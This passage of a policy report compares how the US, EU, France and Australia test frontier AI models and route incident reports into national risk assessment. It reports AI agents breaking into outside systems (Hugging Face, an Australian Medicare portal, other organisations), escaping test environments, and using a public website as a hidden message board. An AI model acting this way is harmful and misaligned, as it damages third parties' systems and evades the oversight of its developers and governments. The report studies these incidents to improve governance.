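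The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November. It has stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August Congress began asking why. It must have stopped recently, since it published a joint assessment of a Chinese model with AISI in July. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

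In September Trump ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order gave the President's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition.

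The new term, "superintelligence", is likely to cause confusion in risk assessment. Researchers normally use it for AI that is far more capable than people, the kind they worry most about losing control of. If officials use it for software such as a spam filter, they will need another term for AI that is far more capable than people.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could change or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others think the arrangement might bring the tiny centre more attention and money.

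Britain's experience partly supports both sides. AISI's move into the Prime Minister's part of government probably helped its directors get a quick response to their November warning. But AISI publishes many of its results, so MPs and outside researchers have some chance of noticing if ministers ignore them. CAISI has moved closer to power and stopped publishing its results, which is a worse combination. If CAISI published even short summaries again, it would answer much of the criticism without revealing anything dangerous.

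### Bills on who should test

Some members of Congress have looked for another body to test AI systems, because CAISI's agreements are voluntary and its leadership keeps changing. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would create a compulsory testing programme in the Energy Department.

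Developers would have to take part before releasing a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and those that released one anyway could be fined at least $1 million a day. The tests would cover the use of models as weapons. They would also cover loss of control, which CAISI's named priorities and the June 2026 order both leave out. The energy secretary would have to propose a permanent system of oversight to Congress.

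The Energy Department's advantages over NIST include supercomputers, secure buildings and thousands of scientists with security clearances. Its laboratories can also work on chemical, biological and nuclear questions without borrowing staff. A $10 million centre could not take on compulsory testing for the whole industry.

The argument against giving the Energy Department this role is that, through the Genesis Mission, it also has a stake in AI's success. Until the 1970s, the Atomic Energy Commission had much the same conflict because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress split it up in 1974, largely because people had stopped trusting it to do both. Safety went to the separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the Energy Department later took over promotion.

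A dangerous model could fall below a fixed computing threshold, because developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount of computing. A threshold based on test results would be better, although somebody would have to test a model before knowing whether the law covered it.

An earlier, milder bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, would have given the AI Safety Institute a basis in law while keeping it in NIST and its tests voluntary. A Senate committee approved it in July 2024, but it did not become law. A statute would have made it harder for later administrations to rename the institute, and would probably have given it steadier funding.

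Whether companies have to cooperate matters more than whether the tester belongs to NIST or the Energy Department. CAISI could lead the unclassified tests and the Energy Department's laboratories the classified ones, much as they do now, under a law that required developers to provide their models to both. The law should also require the testers to report their findings to DHS. Hawley and Blumenthal's supporters and opponents have both said less about this.

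### Who would put the evidence together

DHS takes part in both the risk assessment and the testing, but through different offices. Its science directorate and FEMA commissioned the catastrophic risk assessment, while CISA helps to run the June 2026 framework. If CISA learned that a model could attack power companies without help, it would presumably warn the companies, but the order does not require it to tell the people who estimate catastrophic risk.

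Raman could also connect the two. As head of NIST, he is one of the officials whose representatives DHS must work with under the 2022 Act, and as CAISI's acting director he should see its results. But he already has two demanding jobs, and the Act gives him no reason to send DHS anything until the department starts work on the next report.

In October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of the administration's newest body, a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. According to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the other members are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff.

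Clayton's leadership gives the intelligence agencies a much stronger position than the 2022 Act did. But none of the Force's four members comes from DHS, FEMA, NIST or the Energy Department, so the bodies that assess catastrophes and most of those that test models are not represented. Trump told the Force to keep America ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests. He has not specified its powers or who will oversee it, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

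No single agency has overall responsibility for the risk of an AI catastrophe, but DHS and FEMA must assess it and prepare for the consequences. For attacks on essential services, each sector has its own agency, similar to Britain's lead department rule. The Treasury is responsible for banks, for example, and the Environmental Protection Agency for water. As in Britain, this leaves nobody responsible for an AI agent that people cannot stop.

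The White House has commissioned a report on AI risks from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a group of outside experts. The report could fill some of the gap left by the ten-year cycle, especially if the council used the 2022 Act's format and estimated likelihood and consequences separately. To improve much on RAND's work, the council would need access to unpublished results from the NSA and CAISI.

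For now the administration is relying heavily on the AI companies. On 29 September, the day Trump signed the renaming order, the White House announced a voluntary accord with the industry. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice-president praised the decision to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", but by early November his administration had not explained how it would check that they were doing it.

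## European Union: a regulator with testing powers and a separate civil protection assessment

The European Union's AI Office has legal power over the developers whose models it examines, whereas the American testing centre depends on companies' goodwill. The Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. It can demand documents, test a model without the developer's consent, and require the developer to take the model off the European market. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. By early December the Office had publicly used only the mildest, the demand for information.

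A different Commission department collects the national risk assessments that member states write under civil protection law. Neither civil protection law nor the AI Act requires the AI Office to send that department anything.

### What developers have to assess and report

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, sets basic rules for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for those with "systemic risk". Article 3(65), reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, defines this as risk that comes from a model's most powerful capabilities, can spread widely, and could seriously affect health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Article 51 presumes that a model qualifies if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it, a tenth of the threshold in the American bill that would make testing compulsory.

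A systemic risk can be much smaller than a catastrophe, since a model that violated many people's rights could qualify even if nobody died. Among the more dangerous systemic risks, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The inclusion of loss of control in a binding law is significant because Britain's new register entries and the American centre's named priorities both leave it out.

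Under Article 55, the developer of a model with systemic risk has to:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, which include deliberate attempts to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including those that arise while it is developing the model
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible fixes
- protect the model and the computers that run it against attack

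The developer therefore makes the first assessment, and the AI Office checks it. Developers know their models best, but they also have a product to sell, so the arrangement depends on how well the AI Office checks their assessments.

The reporting duty leaves out many near misses because Article 3(49) defines a serious incident by its consequences: a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. If an AI agent escapes human oversight and somebody stops it in time, there may be nothing to report.

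#### The code of practice

A voluntary code of practice, drawn up under Article 56 and published in July 2025, adds some detail to the Act's requirements. Developers who sign it agree to give the AI Office a safety report on each new model before release. The code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, such as two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Some of these breaches might not meet the Act's own definition of a serious incident.

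Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta has not signed. Meta still has to obey the Act, but must find its own way to show that it does.

### Which powers are in force

Developers' duties under Article 55 began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. In between, the EU amended the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027 or August 2028. Lawmakers rolled back nothing already in force, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, though some people thought the delay applied to the whole Act.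 Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* had pointed out in May that the proposal did not affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

| Article | Power | Publicly known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | The scientific panel can alert the Office to a systemic risk | None |
| 91 | Demand documents and information | Yes, since 24 August |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and require access to it | None |
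| 93 | Require a developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
| 101 | Fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | None |

For a company with annual sales of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

The EU's power to evaluate AI models is unusually strong on paper. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials require access to a model's source code, its weights and the computers that run it. They can ask for everything the developer's own employees can see, and more. They can also make the developer switch off logging, so that it cannot learn what the tests were and train its next model to pass them. Apollo Research has called for this kind of inside access.

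The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing, but it has to consider whether they have had contracts with any AI developer in at least the previous 12 months. The rule is sensible, but many of the best testers earn their living from such contracts.

If the Commission sees a probable breach and an urgent risk of serious damage, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it finishes an investigation. The regulation took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

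### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed to Euractiv that week that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but she did not name the companies that received them (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

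In September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that AI companies had to "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, noted that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents. As far as outsiders can tell, it has not ordered one since.

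On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked outside organisations. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three organisations. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the Office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The Office wanted to know, among other things, whether the companies ran their models in environments the models could not escape.

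The investigation may fail because, according to lawyers who spoke to journalists, the Act's research exemption puts testing outside the Office's authority. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before its developer puts it on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. The Commission could answer that Article 55 explicitly covers risks from a model's development, and that the exemption does not apply to testing in real-world conditions. But an escape from a laboratory test is hard to classify as real-world testing, since nobody meant to test the agents outside the laboratory. The Commission's case is stronger if the model was already on sale in Europe when the agents escaped.

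The same exemption could matter even more for models that companies keep for their own research. If a company never sells such a model, the AI Office may have no clear right to examine it.

#### The scientific panel

The AI Office can call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, mostly academics, who serve for two years and sign confidentiality declarations, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Its members include Yoshua Bengio, who also advises AISI. Alessandro Abate, the AI Office's lead scientific adviser, was still listed as a member in November, which makes the separation between the Office and its independent advisers slightly less clear.

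Under Article 90, the panel can send the Office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Office may then use its powers, but it doesn't have to. These alerts are better suited to reporting a known flaw in a model than a general trend.

On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, the difficulty of monitoring models, and AI that improves itself. AISI's letter to the British prime minister seven weeks later covered much the same subjects. The panel's conclusions do not appear to be public.

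### The civil protection track

The Commission's civil protection and humanitarian aid department, DG ECHO, handles disaster risk. The AI Office belongs to a different department, DG CONNECT, which deals with digital policy.

DG ECHO works under Decision No 1313/2013/EU, the law governing the system European countries use to help each other in disasters. Article 6 requires each member state to assess its disaster risks and send the Commission a summary of the key ones every three years, or sooner if something important changes. By that timetable, the next summaries are due on 31 December 2026. Where appropriate, governments must also describe how they are preparing for unlikely but high-impact risks, a category that loss of control over AI would fit well.

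Each national government decides which risks are key. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states and let them withhold information whose disclosure would harm their essential security interests. The Commission therefore cannot make a government include loss of control over AI among its key risks or reveal a classified cyber scenario.

Article 5 of the same decision requires the Commission to keep an overview of the natural and man-made disaster risks facing the EU. The 2020 edition came out two years before ChatGPT, so it is of little use for judging the risks from current AI.

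The Preparedness Union Strategy of March 2025 promised a single EU-wide assessment of risks and threats of every kind, from floods to sabotage. Sauli Niinistö, a former president of Finland, had recommended one in an October 2024 report for the Commission. The Commission shares the work with the EU's foreign policy chief, whose diplomatic service includes the EU's intelligence analysts. Their involvement should help in assessing risks such as AI-assisted attacks, which depend on both what the technology can do and who wants to use it.

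It is unclear whether the assessment was finished by early December 2026 or whether it will draw on the AI Office's findings. The strategy is a policy document and does not legally require the Office to contribute, but the Office's staff could do so informally because they work for the same Commission.

### One incident report, step by step

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a water company in an EU country and destroys its pumps, leaving a city without drinking water. The agent runs on an American company's model, which is on sale in Europe and counts as having systemic risk. The table shows how information would pass from the developer to the country's emergency planners and back to the Commission.

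| Step | Does EU law require it? |
|---|---|
| The water company warns the national cyber authorities | Yes, within 24 hours, under the NIS2 cybersecurity directive |
| The developer reports the incident to the AI Office | Yes, "without undue delay"; the voluntary code sets a limit of two days |
| The developer tells the national AI authorities | Only "as appropriate" |
| The AI Office demands more information or evaluates the model | No, but it may |
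| The AI Office consults the AI Board, where each member state has a representative | Yes, if it wants to evaluate the model |
| The AI Office tells DG ECHO | No |
| The national AI authority tells emergency planners | Not under the AI Act, though national law might |
| The planners take the incident into account in the national risk assessment | They must assess disaster risks, but they choose which ones |
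| The government sends the Commission a summary | Yes, every three years, for key risks |

The weakest connection is between the AI authorities and the emergency planners. Article 55 mentions "national competent authorities", the bodies that enforce the AI Act in each country, which are usually regulators with no particular role in disasters. Some countries were also slow to set them up. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission who their single point of contact was, according to Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business news site Yicai.

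In this example, the planners would hear about the water failure almost at once because people would have no water. They might not hear whether the same model could attack other water companies or whether the developer had fixed the problem, though in a crisis this bad somebody would probably make contact. The missing link matters more for a near miss, when nobody outside the company notices anything and the planners have no reason to ask.

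The Commission could fix part of this without a new law. The AI Office could send DG ECHO a regular summary of incidents and test results, with business secrets removed, and DG ECHO could pass it to national planners before they revise their assessments.

### Whether legal power produces better information

The Office's dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic are the best evidence that legal power helps. The Office found the documents they provided voluntarily inadequate and could demand more. AISI relies on voluntary access, so it would have had to ask again. Outsiders have not seen the companies' answers, so they can't tell how much more the Office learned.

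The reporting duty has a poorer record. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office but not a May incident involving RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers revealed the RubyGems incident and said OpenAI's agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' account. OpenAI also did not report a case in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board.

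Neither omission necessarily broke the law, given how the Act defines a serious incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack but that companies might not have to report future incidents. Herbosch is a member of the scientific panel, so at least one of the Office's advisers knows the problem well. A clearer reporting threshold that included near misses would probably inform the Office better than larger fines would.

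Voluntary access can also come earlier than mandatory access. AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview in the spring. By June, Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos, while Virkkunen was still explaining that access would become mandatory in August (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Even now, the Office's rights are clearest once a model is on the market, whereas a cooperative company can give a tester access months before release.

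The White House interrupted AISI's voluntary access in September with a request to two companies. A company that sells a model in Europe would risk a fine if it refused the AI Office on the same grounds. It could choose not to sell the model there, but it would lose a large market.

#### Staff, speed and secrecy

A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff in July, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. By comparison, AISI has more than 100 technical staff, though it does not enforce any laws. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the Office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. In a report cited by Lawfare, the think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

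Under the Act, the Office is to receive adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure" (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Its funding therefore still depends on the agreement of those who set the budget.

With so few staff, the Office has to choose which companies to focus on. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for strong enforcement, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few with the most capable models. She also thought the first three to six months would set the tone for years. After four months, the Office has not gone beyond asking questions.

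That may be reasonable, because a regulator should gather facts before it orders a recall. But three months passed between the Hugging Face attack and the first reports of an investigation. If the length of hacking task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimates, it would have grown by more than half in that time. American pressure could slow the Office further. In July, when the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price".

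Secrecy is a harder problem because it comes with the regulator's powers. Companies share their most valuable secrets only if the law protects them, and the Commission's regulation forbids it to disclose business secrets from its proceedings. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. OpenAI did report the attack to the AI Office, but if even Benifei did not know of the report, a civil protection official in a member state had little chance of seeing it.

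The AI Office seems to regard legal power and cooperation as compatible. Since 2025 it has relied mainly on informal talks with companies about compliance, and it planned to use formal powers only where those talks failed, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter. Companies are still talking to the Office, despite British MPs' worry that companies would stop cooperating with a tester that could punish them. However, the Office has not yet punished anyone.

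## France and Australia: an institute under the defence secretariat and one under the industry department

France placed its AI safety institute beside the officials who plan for national crises, while Australia put its own in the industry department, which handles neither disasters nor cyber attacks. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and the Australian institute heard about it three months later.

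### INESIA and the French defence secretariat

The French government announced INESIA, its national institute for AI evaluation and security, on 31 January 2025, ten days before the Paris AI summit. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN) and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate steer it. SGDSN works for the Prime Minister and coordinates security policy across the ministries. The directorate handles industrial policy, which includes helping French AI companies grow.

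INESIA is a partnership without a legal identity of its own. It has four members:

- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, which is attached to SGDSN
- Inria, the national research institute for computer science
- LNE, the national measurement and testing laboratory
- PEReN, a government team of data scientists that helps regulators examine digital platforms

INESIA's member organisations already employed people who knew how to test AI, so France could start without a long round of hiring. The members presumably cover most of the cost from their own budgets, which makes it hard to compare INESIA's budget with that of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which is £66 million a year. The partnership's weakness is that INESIA, as coordinator, has less control over staff than their employers do. If a worrying model needed urgent testing, INESIA would have to ask its members to drop other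 work.

The government gave INESIA three jobs: analysing systemic risks to national security, supporting the regulation of AI, and evaluating models' performance and reliability. Its regulatory role is technical because EU law applies in France and the AI Office in Brussels holds the powers over developers of the most capable models.

INESIA has published less than AISI and, unlike AISI, does not appear to publish regular findings on named frontier models. France took part in the international network's exercise on testing AI agents, published in July 2025. In February 2025, ANSSI and several foreign counterparts published an analysis of cyber risks to AI systems, but this was ANSSI's own project, not INESIA's.

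The main argument for the French arrangement is SGDSN's other work. SGDSN prepares the meetings of the Defence and National Security Council, which the President chairs. It also writes the government-wide plans for major crises, such as Vigipirate for terrorism and Piranet for large cyber attacks, and runs exercises to practise them. If INESIA found that a new model could attack a hospital network without help, it could report this to the staff who write Piranet without going outside SGDSN. In Britain, until July 2026, a similar finding had to pass from one ministry to another.

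It is unknown whether any INESIA finding has reached France's crisis planners. Much of their planning is secret, and there seems to be no public case of an INESIA test changing a plan. The closest thing to a public assessment is the National Strategic Review of July 2025, which SGDSN coordinated. It describes threats up to 2030, mainly from hostile states, but doesn't rate them on a common scale of likelihood and impact, so readers can't check whether INESIA's results have changed a rating.

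### Australia's institute in the industry department

Australia's industry minister, Tim Ayres, and his assistant minister, Andrew Charlton, announced the country's AI safety institute on 25 November 2025. In *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* (Ayres and Charlton, 2025), they promised that it would evaluate new AI capabilities, share information across government, advise on where the law needed updating, and be able to "ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law".

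In a February 2026 briefing, officials at the Department of Industry, Science and Resources told Charlton that the institute was "not a compliance or enforcement body" and had no statutory powers. The department later released the briefing under freedom of information law as part of *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026). The institute is a branch of the department's technology and digital policy division. It has A$29.8 million over four years, or about A$7.5 million a year, which is well under a tenth of the budget of the UK's AISI.

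The branch has four teams. The Emerging AI Risks team looks for new dangers, and the Technical AI Safety Evaluation team tests models. The AI Risk Advisory team advises agencies and deals with the intelligence community. The AI Regulatory Engagement team passes information to regulators and other agencies, then tracks what they do about it, so that no risk is overlooked. AISI has no comparable task in its published remit. If the Australian team does this well, it will know when a finding has reached nobody, but it can't make anyone act on the finding.

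The institute was supposed to be able to test frontier models in-house by 30 April 2026, but in late May the department still described it as "currently being established". It had started testing by July, Charlton said in a speech reported by the Shepparton News. He argued for getting ahead of AI that deceives people or goes its own way "while it's still confined to the testing lab". When he spoke, nobody in Canberra knew that the OpenAI agent had broken into the government website the previous month.

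Researchers at ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, commented that July on the institute's remit, which is broad for a single branch. They pointed to harms that Australians already face, such as scams, voice cloning and apps that create fake nude images, and to AI agents that nobody yet knows how to control.

The institute gets some outside help. In August the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, released a report on AI agents that it had produced with the institute. Gradient Institute's *New report on risks and controls for AI agents* explains the main finding that, as agents interact with more organisations, the means of controlling them increasingly lie outside any one organisation. Services Australia, which runs Medicare, soon faced this problem because it had no say in how OpenAI ran its agent.

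The Department of Industry, Science and Resources also has memorandums of understanding with frontier AI companies, according to its *AI safety science*, and has contributed to several of the international network's joint tests.

#### The agreement with Britain

On 25 May 2026 Australia and Britain signed a memorandum linking their institutes. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), it aims to share expertise on AI capabilities and risks, do joint research on measuring and managing those risks, and support the international network. The British government's announcement, *UK and Australia agree deeper ties to tackle AI risks*, connected the agreement to research showing that AI's hacking abilities were improving faster than ever.

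Australia probably gains more from this than Britain does, because a small branch can use the methods that AISI spent years learning to build tests with. But the published aims don't include access to unreleased models, such as the one OpenAI had kept for internal use that broke into the Medicare portal while running as an agent.

### Who assesses national risks and who defends government systems

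Australia had no national risk assessment in September 2025, according to *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), an article in *The Strategist* on the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's website. To help fill this gap, its authors asked 64 experts in AI and governance to rate five AI threats, using a method based on Britain's national risk assessment.

The experts estimated a 10–20% chance that losing control of an AI system would cause at least "moderate" harm to Australia within five years, meaning ten or more deaths or more than A$20 million in costs. They put the chance of harm from AI that helps people hack or build weapons at 40–50%, and expected that harm, if it occurred, to kill between 201 and 1,000 people a year or cost A$2–20 billion. For each of the five threats, at least 78% of the experts thought the government's current measures were inadequate.

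The article compares loss of control with a pandemic in both likelihood and consequences. Both likelihoods fall in the same British band, 5–25%, but British officials rate the chance of one specified worst-case scenario. The Australian experts rated the chance of any harm above a low threshold, so an accident that killed ten people would count. By these experts' own estimates, the chance of an AI catastrophe on the scale of a severe pandemic must be lower than 10–20%, but we can't tell from the published ratings how much lower.

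The argument about responsibility has held up better. Aviation regulators could deal with AI in aircraft and medical regulators with AI in medical devices, but nobody was responsible for "understanding and addressing" the risks of general-purpose AI. The institute, announced 11 weeks later, took on the first of those tasks, understanding the risks.

More bodies share responsibility for cyber security. The Department of Home Affairs sets protective security policy, and its minister, Tony Burke, is also the cyber security minister. The National Cyber Security Coordinator brings agencies together during a major incident. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), an intelligence agency in the defence portfolio, gives technical advice and helps victims of attacks. Each agency is responsible for securing its own systems.

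Home Affairs has also assessed AI as a danger to essential services. In its 2026 review of critical infrastructure, it called AI a "dominant threat multiplier", according to Mills (2026) in *Critical Infrastructure AI Threat Rises in Australia*. This is similar to the assessment in the British register.

In a 2026 Protective Security Policy Framework advisory, *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era*, the Australian government warned its agencies that frontier AI would bring a "vulnerability storm" to anyone with old systems and weak security habits. According to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*, the advisory told agencies that they didn't need the most advanced models to protect themselves and should instead follow ASD's standard advice properly. The Medicare incident partly supports this, because the agent got in through a flaw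 that could be exploited without a password.

### The Medicare incident

An OpenAI model was researching how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. It was an experimental model that OpenAI used for training and evaluation, without the full safeguards of a public product, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The model first tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website that Services Australia runs.

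The agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions typed into the public reporting page. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI had not authorised any of this, and said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or passwords. The agent also accessed three other systems that month, according to a Guardian report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

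#### Who knew, and when

Ministers tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament on 23 November, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to reconstruct the sequence of events. The table combines that timeline with other published dates. Times are in Australian Eastern Standard Time. Some reports date the breach to 18 June because of the time difference.

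| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who now knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5am | The agent broke into the portal | Apparently nobody |
| By 12 August | OpenAI found the incident while reviewing billions of past agent runs | OpenAI's security team |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emailed an inbox for security tips from the public | Nobody new, as the email sat unread |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | Staff found the email in a daily check | Services Australia's cyber team |
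| 14 September | The agency's security chief alerted colleagues to a "potential vulnerability" | Its technology executives |
| 15 September | Staff confirmed the flaw and told ASD's cyber centre | ASD |
| About 19 September | News of the incident reached the centre of government | The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute |
| 24 September | The government published terms of reference for a review | The public |

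About 92 days passed between the breach and the news reaching the Prime Minister's office. OpenAI took 54 days to find the incident and at least 29 more to send the email, and the government took the other nine. Faster handling in Canberra would have helped, particularly if the agent had still been active, but it could have cut the delay by only a tenth.

The nine days still show how responsibility for the problem was assigned. OpenAI described it as a "security vulnerability" and sent it to the inbox for security vulnerabilities, so Services Australia's staff confirmed the flaw and worked on fixing it. That was the correct response to a website flaw, but it didn't address whether the same model could get into other agencies' systems. That question was for ASD and the institute, and the institute didn't yet know about the problem.

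#### Who led the response

Services Australia led the technical work because it owned the website. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) then took over and ran a rapid review with the National Cyber Security Coordinator, ASD, the institute and Services Australia. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* required the reviewers to examine "roles and responsibilities and escalation pathways" for incidents involving AI, and what AI companies should have to report. This suggests that the government did not already have a clear lead agency for such incidents.

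In late September, the Australian government ordered departments to urgently review the security of outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). It also set up a taskforce.

The institute played a small part. It learned of the incident on about day nine and contributed to the review. There is no public sign that it examined the model, and it had no power to make OpenAI provide a model. OpenAI did not contact the institute first, although the institute was the government's official centre of expertise on AI safety. The reviewers asked the institute to consider what capacity it needed for research and testing, which suggests that it may not have had enough.

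Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor, and they would score very low on the British impact scale. The incident is more useful as a near miss. An agent with an ordinary research task attacked a government server to get data that was behind a barrier, and the company responsible didn't notice for almost eight weeks.

### The rules Australia has proposed

On 10 November Albanese published and accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. He withheld the full report, apparently for national security reasons. The defence minister, Richard Marles, told reporters that the report found Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections in place". Outsiders can't check this claim, and the Medicare flaw is evidence against it for at least one system.

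Several recommendations call only for officials to consider a measure. The third calls for the government to consider making it compulsory to report AI safety incidents within a time limit. These incidents would include misaligned behaviour, in which an AI system acts against its developer's intentions. The fourth calls for ways to encourage companies to report near misses. The eighth covers criminal law, including a possible offence of "failure to prevent" harm by an AI model, which would apply if the developer had not taken reasonable steps.

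Albanese went further than the recommendations and announced an AI safety regulator that could impose large penalties on companies that broke mandatory safety rules, refused independent checks of their models or failed to report incidents to the government quickly. The institute would carry out the checks, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported that the rules would apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

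This would separate testing from enforcement in Australia, a division that British MPs recommended eight days later. Companies would have to give the institute access, and it would need far more testers. Prins Ralson, the head of the Australian Computer Society, asked where those people were in the plan.

#### Whether the rules would have caught the breach

Much depends on what companies must report. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, so reading some files on a statistics server might not qualify. A duty to report misaligned behaviour would cover the Medicare breach even if it harmed nobody.

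The starting point of the time limit matters just as much. If the law gave companies 24 hours from discovering an incident, OpenAI would have had to notify Australia by about 13 August, four weeks earlier than it did. But the breach would already have been 55 days old. To shorten the 54 days before discovery, the law would have to make companies monitor their agents while they run. One of the six obligations under consideration, security controls at every stage of development, could do this if the final rules explicitly require monitoring.

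The recommendations are also in tension. Australian law already limits how the government can use what companies tell ASD and the National Cyber Security Coordinator about a cyber attack, so that victims aren't afraid to ask for help. The reviewers suggested similar protection for AI developers that report problems. A company that could face prosecution for failing to prevent harm would want to know before reporting a problem whether the report could be used against it. Parliament could protect honest and prompt reports while leaving companies liable for what investigators find by other means.

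The AI researcher Toby Walsh thinks fines can't work on companies this rich and wants the people in charge to be criminally liable. OpenAI will not face criminal penalties for the June breach, according to Bot Mutiny, and Albanese did not directly answer a reporter who asked whether the new laws would have covered it.

Under one less noticed recommendation, agencies responsible for national crisis plans are to consider how AI could affect the hazards in those plans, and to report their findings and any proposed changes by the end of 2026. This resembles the British requirement that risk owners show how AI makes their risks worse. The review is an obvious use for the institute's findings, if the agencies ask for them. In October, Britain began planning specifically for incidents with AI agents, and Australia could usefully add such an incident to its list of hazards.

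### What each placement gains and loses

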